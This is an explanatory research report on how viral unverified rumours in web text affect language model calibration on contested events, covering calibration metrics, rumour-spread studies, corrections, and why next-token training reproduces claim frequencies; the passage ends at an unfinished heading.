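# How viral unverified claims in web text affect language model calibration on contested events

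## What is an unverified viral claim, and when is a model calibrated about one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the web. Web text about a war, a shooting or an election contains many claims that nobody had confirmed when people posted them. Some of these claims go viral, meaning that users copy them thousands of times within hours or days, often before anyone has checked them. A model trained on the copies may later present the claim as settled fact, or with more confidence than the evidence justified. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but mostly with invented facts or questions that already had answers, and seldom with real rumours about events still in dispute.

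### Unverified does not mean false

A rumour here means a claim in circulation that nobody has reliably confirmed or refuted at the time. It may later prove true or false. Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, define the word in much the same way, and add that some rumours turn out partly false and some never resolve. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018) instead adopts a definition "strictly equivalent to verified fake information", a usage that Zubiaga and colleagues reject as a mistake. That definition is useful for building falsehood detectors, which need labelled falsehoods to learn from, but not for asking how confident a model should be in an unverified claim, because it covers only claims already known to be false.

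Whether a claim is a rumour depends on the evidence for it. The psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, give the example of Hiroshima, where people traded explanations in the week after the bombing. One was that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine petrol mist. Another was that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. The second explanation was correct, but it was still a rumour because the evidence for it was weak.

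A contested event is one whose facts are still disputed or not yet established by reliable evidence. Contested events are usually breaking news, but a dispute can also last for years.

Events in Iran in early 2026 produced a true rumour and a false one within days of each other. On Saturday 28 February, Israel and the United States bombed Tehran. Israeli officials said the strikes had killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and President Trump then announced the death, while Iran's foreign ministry maintained that Khamenei was safe. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, described videos of street celebrations circulating from Karaj, Shiraz, Isfahan and other cities while state media coverage stayed largely unchanged for hours. Gambrell, Lidman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Iranian Supreme Leader Khamenei dies after major attack* that Iranian state media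 confirmed the death early on Sunday.

The false one concerned his wife, Mansoureh Khojasteh Bagherzadeh. On 2 March, according to ETV Bharat's *Iran Media Reporting That Wife Of Khamenei Died* (2026), Iranian media said that she had died after being in a coma since the strikes. Ten days later Fars, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, denied the reports and said she was alive. Iran International's *Khamenei's wife is alive, IRGC outlet says denying official reports* (2026) notes that people had begun to question the reports that day, after her son, the new supreme leader, did not mention her death in his first statement. Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, now counts her as injured and leaves the entry open to revision.

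The true claim, that Khamenei was dead, arguably had weaker public support than the false one. On the evening of 28 February, Israel was asserting it and Iran, the other side in the war, was denying it. The false claim came from Iran's own media, and for ten days no Iranian outlet seems to have retracted it. A careful reader could reasonably have thought the false claim more probable. The case also shows that calling a claim "verified" requires saying by whom as well as when. Anyone who trusted Israeli officials could treat Khamenei's death as confirmed on the Saturday, but the safer date is the Sunday, when Iran acknowledged it.

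### How a model comes by what it says

Most of what a model can say without looking anything up comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly. The penalty depends only on what the text contained, not on whether it was true.

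Pretraining data also stops at some date. If a collection ended on 5 March 2026, it could include many reports of Khojasteh's death but not the correction, which nobody had written yet.

In continual pretraining, developers run the same next-word exercise on a finished model with new text. They use it to bring a model up to date or to teach it a specialist field. Experimenters use it too, since pretraining a large model from scratch for every test would cost far too much. For instance, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave models extra training on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and gave otherwise identical models the true sentences instead. Comparing the two separates the effect of the falsehood from the effect of further training.

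Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it produce answers and reward the better ones. Much of how an assistant responds comes from this stage, including when it hedges, names a source or declines to answer. A model with a strong tendency to repeat a rumour after pretraining can therefore still learn in post-training to add "according to unconfirmed reports". It can also learn a confident style that leaves out doubts expressed in the original material.

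The last route, retrieval, does not change the model's internal numbers. The system fetches documents, typically search results, and the model reads them while it answers. Whatever its training data contained, a chatbot with search could have found the false report about Khojasteh on 3 March and the correction on 12 March. So when a public chatbot repeats a rumour, it may have picked it up in training or from a page it has just read, and an outside tester who sees only the answer often cannot tell which.

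### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. If it gives 70% to each of a hundred claims, about seventy of them should turn out true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so we can't judge it from a single claim that got 70% and proved false.

Expected calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence (say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that proved true, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

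ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share true in bin|

The Brier score works claim by claim. It is the mean squared gap between the probability p that the model gave and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the calibration error. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of ten rumours, and four later prove true. Each true rumour adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.04 + 4.86 = 4.90, so the Brier score is 0.49. All ten answers fall in one bin, where average confidence is 90% and 40% of the rumours are true, so the calibration error is 50 points. A second model gives every rumour 40%. Each true rumour now adds 0.36 and each false one 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.24 and the calibration error is zero.

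The second model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate true rumours from false ones. Suppose a third model gives 80% to five of the rumours, including all four true ones, and 0% to the rest. Expected calibration error is zero for both models, but the third has a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the second, because the Brier score also measures how well a model separates true claims from false ones. The first model's Brier score of 0.49 is the sum of 0.25 for miscalibration (the 50-point gap, squared) and the same 0.24 that the second model gets for failing to discriminate.

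The Brier score also encourages forecasters to report their probabilities honestly. If a claim has a 40% chance of being true, a forecaster who reports r can expect a penalty of 0.4(1 − r)² + 0.6r², which is smallest when r is 0.4. For this reason, researchers have tried the score as a training reward.

Ten rumours would be far too few to test calibration. Even if each had a 40% chance of being true, the number of true ones would typically differ from four by one or two. Using rumours about the same event makes a test even less reliable, because one fact can settle several of them at once.

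### Three measurements that can disagree

"The model's confidence" can refer to at least three quantities. One is the probability that the model assigns to a particular wording. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate it by multiplying them across a sentence such as "Khojasteh died on 2 March". The result depends heavily on phrasing, because a long sentence scores lower than a short one and the probability of a claim is divided among its paraphrases. Researchers therefore tend to compare rival wordings. Tian and Rizoiu compare the average log probability per token of the true capital with that of the false one, and they caution that the resulting preference is not the probability that the model will write the false name.

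Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is when asked, either as a number or in words such as "probably". There is reason to doubt that it reflects anything inside the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes results suggesting that such scores imitate the way people express confidence in the training text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right. That information and the models' stated confidence followed almost unrelated internal directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction).

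Researchers have not fully settled which of these two quantities is better calibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that token probabilities were the best calibrated measure and stated percentages the worst in multiple-choice tests across several languages. It also found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, harmed the calibration of the internal measures and improved that of the stated ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability on exam questions in African languages, but almost no difference between them in English. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier comparisons have reached opposite results, and which quantity does better can depend on the method of comparison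 even when the answers stay the same. A finding that models are "overconfident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity the researchers measured.

The assertion rate is the share of answers that state a given claim as fact, without attribution or doubt. "Khojasteh died on 2 March" counts, but "Iranian media reported that she had died" does not. Somebody has to read the answers to count them properly. Tian and Rizoiu could not rely on a keyword search because one answer may name both the true capital and the false one. Instead, two annotators sorted 660 answers without knowing which training each model had received, and they agreed on 656. Such high agreement is perhaps unsurprising for capital cities, and answers about a messy news event leave more room for dispute.

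Suppose a model gives Khojasteh's death 40% when someone asks for a number, but writes in a summary of the war, "His wife died two days later." *MetaFaith* (2025) scores how well an answer's wording matches the model's confidence. It breaks the answer into assertions, rates how decisively each one is worded on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts from 1 the average distance between that rating and the model's own confidence. If 40% is the model's real confidence, the flat sentence scores 1 − |1 − 0.4| = 0.4. This match between wording and confidence is called faithful calibration, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes it from calibration in the ordinary sense. A model that is 95% sure of a false rumour and words it accordingly is entirely faithful, even though it is wrong.

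In three of the model families that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals, some answers asserted the false capital even though the true one had the higher wording probability. They found no case of the opposite. A researcher who checked only the probabilities would have missed that some models were still asserting the false capital.

### Scoring a claim that has no answer yet

All the scores above except the assertion rate and faithfulness need an outcome, and an open rumour has none. A researcher can record the model's answer while the claim is open and score it once the facts are known. Tests on questions that resolve later work this way, and Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, put circulating claims to chatbots both before and after it had written about them. But the rumours that resolve are not a representative sample of all rumours. Those that interest journalists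 or embarrass a government probably get an answer sooner, and some rumours are never resolved. A resolution can also be wrong. A researcher who treated Khojasteh's death as settled on 3 March would have marked down every model that doubted it.

Scoring a model after the outcome is known also ignores its reasoning, so a reckless guess that turns out right scores better than a sensible doubt that turns out wrong. An alternative is to compare the model's confidence with the evidence available at the time, for example by asking a panel of experts to read only what existed on that date and give a probability. This comes closest to what we want to know, but it is hard to do well. Experts who remember how the story ended will struggle to set that aside, and on the evening of 28 February two well-informed people could have disagreed widely about how far to trust either government. If the model answers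 in words, someone must also convert them into numbers, and Terranova and colleagues argue that readers' understanding of hedges is too vague, and varies too much between languages, for a single number to represent each hedge.

Counting unattributed assertions requires neither the wait nor the panel. If nobody has established a claim, an answer that states it as fact is overconfident, even if the claim later turns out to be true. But the count doesn't measure how much doubt was appropriate. It would penalize a model equally for stating Khamenei's death as fact on the Saturday evening and for stating his wife's death as fact on the Monday. It would also give a perfect score to a model that put "reportedly" in front of every sentence, including those about facts proved long ago.

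## How do rumours spread, and do corrections catch up?

A model can pick up doubt about a rumour in pretraining only if people wrote their doubts down. So it matters how many people passed the rumour on, how many questioned it, and when. Most of the large studies use data from Twitter (now X), and their results may not carry over to news sites or forums.

### False claims reach more people

The best-known result comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which analysed about 126,000 rumour cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is one original tweet with all its retweets, so a claim that ten people tweet independently, with no retweets, has ten cascades of size one. To find cascades, the researchers collected replies that linked to any of six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and took the tweet that each reply was answering.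 They labelled each cascade true, false or mixed using the websites' verdicts, which agreed 95 to 98% of the time.

True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers controlled for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Automated accounts did not explain the gap, because they sped up true and false claims about equally. False claims also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, though the researchers do not claim that this novelty caused the retweets.

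The sample included a cascade only if somebody had replied to it with a link to a fact-check. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and people may well have different reasons for posting such a link under a true claim than under a false one. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students judge 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and found nearly identical differences between true and false claims. This largely addresses the concern about fact-checkers' choices, but rumours that are never resolved can't be labelled true or false in either sample.

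Later work has narrowed the finding. Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false claims spread through longer chains of people than true ones. But large cascades are usually deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data by comparing true and false cascades of equal size, and the structural differences almost entirely disappeared. The remaining difference is that false cascades are larger.

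Juul and Ugander's explanation is that false claims are simply more infectious. Suppose each share leads on average to R further shares, with R below 1. In the simplest model, a cascade averages 1/(1 − R) posts, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 5 when R is 0.8. A moderate difference in people's willingness to share can therefore produce a large difference in audience. In Juul, Strogatz and Ugander's simulations in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, raising R makes large cascades more likely but does not change what a cascade of a given size looks like.

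A second reason to set aside the findings about shape is that Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to guess who saw the claim from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt over 40,000 of the Vosoughi cascades under nine other sets of assumptions. For cascades of about 100 users or more, the different reconstructions shared fewer than a fifth of their links on average. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) found that falsehood was associated with more retweeting after controlling for cascade size, and that the association was stronger further down the chain. But a user's position in the chain depends on those guesses, whereas cascade size is just a count of users.

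Even the size of a cascade is an imperfect measure of how much training text a rumour produces, because a retweet adds a copy but no new wording. Vosoughi and colleagues also counted each rumour's separate cascades, meaning the number of people who posted it independently. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades. They also mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares each than false ones. The 2018 result therefore doesn't show that the web holds more text asserting false rumours than true ones.

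### While the claim is still open

Vosoughi and colleagues sorted claims by verdicts that often came after the claims had spread. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, separated what users wrote before a rumour was settled from what they wrote afterwards. Journalists on the team followed nine news stories as they happened, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris, the Sydney café siege and Vladimir Putin's unexplained ten-day absence. They picked out widely retweeted tweets that introduced rumours and later, where they could, marked the tweet that settled each one. Crowdworkers then labelled the 4,842 tweets in 330 conversations for whether each tweet supported or denied the rumour and how certain it sounded.

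Of the 330 rumour threads, 159 turned out true, 68 turned out false and 103 never resolved. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one over 14 hours. These delays cover only the 129 of the 227 resolved rumours that had a tweet settling them. Some of the others may have resolved after the data collection ended, so the typical delay could be longer.

The split between true and false gives a rough benchmark for calibration. Since 70% of the resolved threads were true, a model that gave each of them a 70% probability would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A model that stated them all as fact, at 100%, would have scored 0.30. These figures are only indicative, because several threads often concerned the same story and the unresolved third is excluded. They suggest that rumours in breaking news are more likely to be true than false, but that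 a model that stated them all as fact would be wrong about three times in ten.

Before a rumour was resolved, tweets supporting it tended to outnumber denials and requests for evidence, whether it later proved true or false. Denials outnumbered support only after someone had debunked a false rumour. The imbalance was greater among retweets. Users retweeted early tweets supporting an unresolved rumour far more than any other kind, mostly within the first 20 minutes, and retweeted denials least, even correct ones. In the Charlie Hebdo data, 96% of rumour retweets passed on claims that were still unverified, and almost all the rest passed on inaccurate ones.

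Before rumours were resolved, tweets about false ones sounded about as certain as tweets about true ones. In the median false rumour, 62% of the tweets that crowdworkers rated for certainty sounded fully certain, against 58% in the median true one. Tweets about false rumours also cited evidence, such as a link or a picture, at least as often. Accounts with many followers relative to the number they followed, mostly news organisations, were more likely to support a rumour and to sound certain about it, whether or not it was true. The crowdworkers agreed with the majority label on certainty only about 61% of the time, so small differences mean little. But if the pattern is right, readers could not have used a confident tone or a well-known source to judge which unresolved rumours to believe, and a model trained on the same tweets would probably do no better from those cues alone.

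In a smaller study, early tweets supporting a rumour got more retweets if the rumour later proved true than if it proved false, which points the opposite way from Vosoughi and colleagues' finding. The difference was modest (p = 0.027). The smaller study sampled prominent tweets about a few big news events, while Vosoughi and colleagues covered anything that fact-checkers had examined over eleven years, including urban legends. The smaller study's sample is closer to contested events, so falsehood's advantage may be weaker there than the larger study suggests.

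The ratio of supporting to denying tweets also varies widely between events. Zubiaga and colleagues cite earlier counts for false rumours after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, where supporting tweets outnumbered debunking ones by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, the ratio was about 1 to 1.

### Rumours return

A rumour's first burst may end within an hour, but many rumours come back. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, followed 123 stories that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated, using about 1.9 million tweets from 2016 to 2022. To track the claim itself, they first removed tweets that doubted or contradicted the story or linked to either website. They counted a day as a peak if it had more tweets than any other day within a week on either side and at least a tenth as many as the story's busiest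 day. The median story had two peaks, and one had 31. Half of the stories lasted longer than 145 days.

To find out which stories return, they put the fact-checkers' ratings on a scale from −2 (false) to 2 (true) and fitted the number of peaks with

log μ = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

where μ is the model's expected count and x is the rating. A negative β₁ means that falser stories return more often. A negative β₂ means that stories in the middle of the scale do, the ones rated mostly false, mixed or mostly true. Both came out negative (−0.31 and −0.36), which puts the top of the fitted curve between "mixed" and "mostly false".

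The effect of ambiguity is more secure than the effect of falsehood. It held up when Kauk and colleagues changed the thresholds, used other statistical tests and controlled for features of the tweets and the people who posted them. The effect of falsehood was inconsistent. A model using only falsehood predicted the number of peaks no better than one that ignored the ratings, and even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation. An earlier study of 17 political rumours had found that false ones resurfaced repeatedly and true ones never did, but the larger sample suggests that this was an accident of the small sample. "Ambiguous" here means that a fact-checker found the story partly true, not that nobody has yet managed to check it. It seems plausible that unchecked rumours return for similar reasons, but Kauk and colleagues did not test that.

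When a rumour resurfaces after it has been corrected, people post new copies of the claim. A later crawl for training data therefore collects more repetitions as well as more corrections.

### Community Notes usually come late

Community Notes has been the most closely studied form of correction since 2021. Users of X write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and a note becomes visible to everyone once enough raters who tend to disagree with one another find it helpful. Many posts never get a visible note, and the others get one at different times, so researchers can estimate a note's effect.

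Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated how much notes reduce reposts, using posts from March to June 2023. They compared each noted post with a weighted combination of similar posts without a visible note, chosen to follow the same path until the note appeared. Notes cut reposts by 46.1% after they were attached, but by only 11.6% over the whole life of the post. The ratio of these figures suggests that roughly three quarters of the spread had already happened when the note appeared. The total reduction was smaller when notes took longer to appear, falling from 24.9% in the fastest of four groups to 12.3%, 4.3% and then 0.1% in the slowest.

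A larger analysis, the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, also found that notes reduced later spread, by 61.2% on average, but often came too late for the most viral stage. It covered 237,180 cascades with more than 431 million reposts. The difference between 46% and 61% is not very important here, since both figures describe only what happens after a note appears.

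*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing Community Notes significantly reduced retweets and likes for misleading tweets overall. This is compatible with notes reducing engagement with individual posts, because few misleading posts get a note in time or at all. *The trust consensus paradox*, a report from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note. During hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled got a note, after 46 hours on average.

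The rating system may not explain all of that delay. The median false rumour in Zubiaga and colleagues' data took over 14 hours to resolve, nearly as long as the median note. The two samples aren't comparable in detail, and plenty of misleading posts repeat claims that were debunked years ago. But when a claim about an unfolding event is new, much of the wait may be because nobody yet knows the answer. Faster note-writing would not remove that part of the wait, even now that X accepts notes written by AI, a change described in the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The system relied entirely on human participants until late 2025, so the 2023 estimates may understate how quickly notes arrive today.

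Notes also lead people to take posts down. The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose notes had stayed private, and the Giessen analysis puts the increase in deletions at 94.3%. A crawl includes a deleted claim only if it reached the post before the deletion. Corrected users don't seem to become more careful, however. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in their later misleading posts, though their new posts drew fewer reposts for a short time.

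### Belief after a correction

Even people who see a correction remain partly influenced by the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read that a fire started near stored paint, later learn that there was no paint, and still mention paint when asked why the smoke was so thick.

Two analyses found that misinformation still has some effect after it is corrected, but they differ on how much. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, a small part of the effect remained (r = −0.05, where zero would mean that nothing remained). Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, found a much larger remaining effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. The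 two analyses drew on different sets of experiments, and their results are too far apart to quote a single number with confidence.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when people had already seen the misinformation several times, when time had passed before the correction, and when the original source seemed credible. The false report that Khamenei's wife had died probably met all three conditions.

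Repetition also affects what people share. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to share statements they had seen before, true or false, although they still shared true statements more overall. Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, found a similar pattern among election rumours on the social network Truth Social in 2024, where the probability of sharing rose with each exposure. This second finding is weaker evidence that repetition causes sharing, because people who see a rumour often may belong to circles that would have shared it anyway. Together with the experiments on correction, these findings offer a plausible reason why people keep posting corrected claims, but none of the studies measured how much web text this produces.

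### An illustrative count

No study seems to have counted how many copies of a rumour, and how many corrections, a web crawl would hold at different dates. The count below is only an illustration. It is based on a hypothetical false rumour that people repeat in 10,000 posts over a year, and a hypothetical crawl that captures every post, counts each retweet as a post and loses nothing to deletion. What real crawlers and filters keep may be very different.

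Some of the inputs come from the studies above:

- On average, 43% of the tweets in Kauk and colleagues' stories fell on the busiest day. The count treats that as the first day, which gives 4,300 repetitions.
- Of the tweets that Kauk and colleagues matched to a story, 32.4% contained words such as "fake news", contradicted the claim or linked to a fact-checking website. Treating all of these as corrections gives 4,800 for every 10,000 repetitions by the end of the year.
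- For the first day, the count borrows the middle of the three Boston ratios, 18 repetitions to each correction.
- Zubiaga and colleagues' certainty ratings suggest that about 60% of posts sound fully certain. The count treats the other 40% of repetitions as hedged, though those ratings also covered replies and denials.

The pace in between is invented. The count supposes that two thirds of everything posted after the first day appears within the first month.

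| Crawl taken after | Flat repetitions | Hedged repetitions | Corrections | Repetitions per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2,580 | 1,720 | 240 | 18 |
| One month | 4,860 | 3,240 | 3,280 | 2.5 |
| One year | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 2.1 |

The first row depends almost entirely on which event the ratio comes from. The ratio for Boston's most lopsided rumour would give about 100 corrections on the first day, compared with 860 for its least lopsided rumour and 4,300 for the Chilean earthquake. For the report about Khamenei's wife, the correct number is probably close to zero, because the denial came ten days later.

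The last row is less certain than it looks. Kauk and colleagues studied only stories that fact-checkers had taken up, and they built their searches from the fact-checkers' keywords. About a fifth of the stories were true or mostly true, so some of the links counted here as corrections would have confirmed the claim. If nobody checks a rumour and the ratio stays at 18 to 1, a crawl after a year contains about 560 corrections instead of 4,800. Whether anyone checks the rumour affects this count more than whether the crawl takes place after a month or a year.

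## Why would predicting text turn a repeated claim into a stated fact?

Pretraining penalises a model least when its probabilities match the frequencies in its text. It follows that if most documents state a rumour as fact, the model that predicts them best will usually do the same, however weak the evidence was. Several features of real training can weaken this effect, but researchers have tested only some of them.

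### The best prediction copies the frequencies

Suppose that many documents mention Khamenei's wife, and that a share q of them go on to say she died. If the model gives that continuation a probability p, its average penalty is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the average penalty is lowest. With more than two continuations, the average penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, which has no term for whether she actually died and is lowest when every pᵢ equals its qᵢ.

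Suppose 900 of 1,000 documents about a rumour assert it, 60 hedge it and 40 correct it, and that these are the three possible continuations. The best-fitting model assigns them probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, for an average penalty of 0.39. A more cautious model that asserted the claim 40% of the time, hedged it 50% and corrected it 10% would have an average penalty of 0.96. Further training on the same documents would make the cautious model less cautious.

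The chance that the claim is true is a separate matter, and the counts can't settle it alone. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it is true = odds beforehand × (chance of this mixture if true ÷ chance of this mixture if false)

In Zubiaga and colleagues' breaking-news data, 70% of the resolved threads turned out true, so the odds that a rumour was true were 7 to 3 before counting any tweets. Supporting tweets tended to outnumber denials before a rumour was resolved, whether or not it was true, so a majority of supporting tweets may be only weak evidence that a rumour is true. If true and false rumours had such a majority equally often, the chance that the rumour is true would stay at 70%. If false rumours had one twice as often, the chance would drop to about 54%. When 900 documents all repeat one report, they provide roughly as much evidence as that report alone.

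A model can therefore be well calibrated about what people write but poorly calibrated about whether it is true. When it assigns a 90% probability to a text asserting a rumour, the text does assert it 90% of the time. But if only 70% of such rumours are true, that 90% is 20 points too high as a measure of confidence in the rumour.

Users don't normally see the 90%. Someone who asks once gets one answer, which is a flat statement nine times in ten. A system that always chose the most probable of the three continuations would assert the claim every time.

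This may seem to conflict with evidence that base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated on factual questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They suggest this is because a model that was 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting probability away from its most likely answers, and training should find such an easy improvement.

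In that argument, though, "right" means matching the answer in the data. On trivia, most text presumably gives the correct answer, so a model calibrated to the text is also calibrated to the world. The two can differ for an unresolved rumour, where the same pressure would make the model's confidence match the share of documents making the claim. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test that case.

### Which frequencies the model learns

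The 90% in the example is an average over all 1,000 documents, but a model predicts each word from the text before it. Suppose 200 of the documents are news articles, of which 110 assert the claim, 55 hedge it and 35 correct it. The other 800 are social media posts, of which 790 assert it. The model should then assert the claim about 99% of the time when it continues a post and 55% of the time when it continues a news article. The wording of a question could have a similar effect. "Is it true that..." often comes before a debunking, so the model might express more doubt in response to that phrase than to a request for a summary.

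Hedges in the training text don't reliably show how strong the evidence for a claim is. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 expressions of certainty or doubt to trivia questions and measured how often models answered correctly. GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On one set of questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's..." and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's...".

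The pretraining data may explain this. In a popular dataset, Zhou and colleagues found that on question-and-answer websites, words of uncertainty were more common in answers and words of certainty were more common in questions. Someone asking for help might write "I'm sure I installed it properly", and the expert who replies might begin "I think". A model that learned this pattern would be copying how people write on those websites. The models are old, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4, at about three points on one set of questions compared with nearly eight for GPT-3. But the finding fits Zubiaga and colleagues' observation that tweets about false rumours sounded about as certain as tweets about true ones.

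Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, can greatly change the frequencies. Suppose 860 of the 900 assertions are copies of ten texts, while the other 40 and all the hedges and corrections have their own wording. Keeping one copy of each text leaves 50 assertions, 60 hedges and 40 corrections, so the assertion rate falls from 90% to a third. If 900 journalists had each rewritten the story in their own words, a filter that looks for matching text would leave the rate at 90%.

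### Random errors and consistent ones

A model also has to predict everything else in its training data, and a claim that conflicts with that other text may be harder to learn. For example, text about chemistry and physics might make it harder to learn the rumour that a mist of petrol had destroyed Hiroshima.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct answers when frequency gives them no advantage. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In some texts the errors were random. In others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, so that they were consistent with one another. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch and measured

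share = P(correct answer) ÷ [P(correct answer) + total P of all the wrong answers the error generator could produce]

A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer exactly 50% of the probability. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave it 59.0%. Against the consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%. The false rule's answers were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability, so the models did not really prefer the false rule. Among answers of equal length, the correct answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The three smaller models did not prefer the truth over random errors either, partly because they spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in the text.

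Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Correct answers scored about 55 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against errors that followed a consistent rule. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, such as changing every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in slightly under half of the comparisons.

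Models preferred the false answer in most comparisons once the consistent errors became more common than the truth. They did so in 72% of comparisons when the errors made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when the errors made up 80%.

It isn't clear why random errors do worse. Krestnikov first suspected that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but withdrew the idea after two experiments failed to support it. One of the consistent rules was also an exception, as it corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem and left the correct answer with 55.6%.

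### Which kind of error is a rumour?

A rumour that circulates in one version probably resembles the consistent false rule more than the random errors. This is an inference, since Krestnikov did not test rumours or make claims about commercial models. Correct mathematics follows rules that a model can learn from other problems, but little in the public record before 12 March could have shown a model, or anyone else, that Khamenei's wife was alive, and the reports of her death agreed with one another. The frequencies of the competing claims were also much more lopsided than any Krestnikov tested.

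The comparison has weak points. A model can learn a false rule as a pattern because the rule covers thousands of problems, but it has to memorise a rumour as a single claim. Later text can also correct a rumour. Someone falsely reported dead may give interviews or appear in photographs, and a model would predict text about these better if it had learned that she was alive. This helps only if the training data extends far enough beyond the event.

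Some rumours come in many versions, which makes them more like the random errors. Suppose half the documents about an attack give the correct death toll and the rest are split equally among ten wrong figures. A model that matches frequencies gives the correct toll 50% and each wrong one 5%, so choosing the most probable figure gives the right answer even if training has no tendency to favour truth. Krestnikov found that this splitting had inflated scores on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. The model that gave correct answers 59.0% of the probability ranked the correct answer higher in 87.4% of those comparisons. A false claim doesn't split this way when everyone repeats the same name or the same yes-or-no claim.

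### What happened with popular misconceptions

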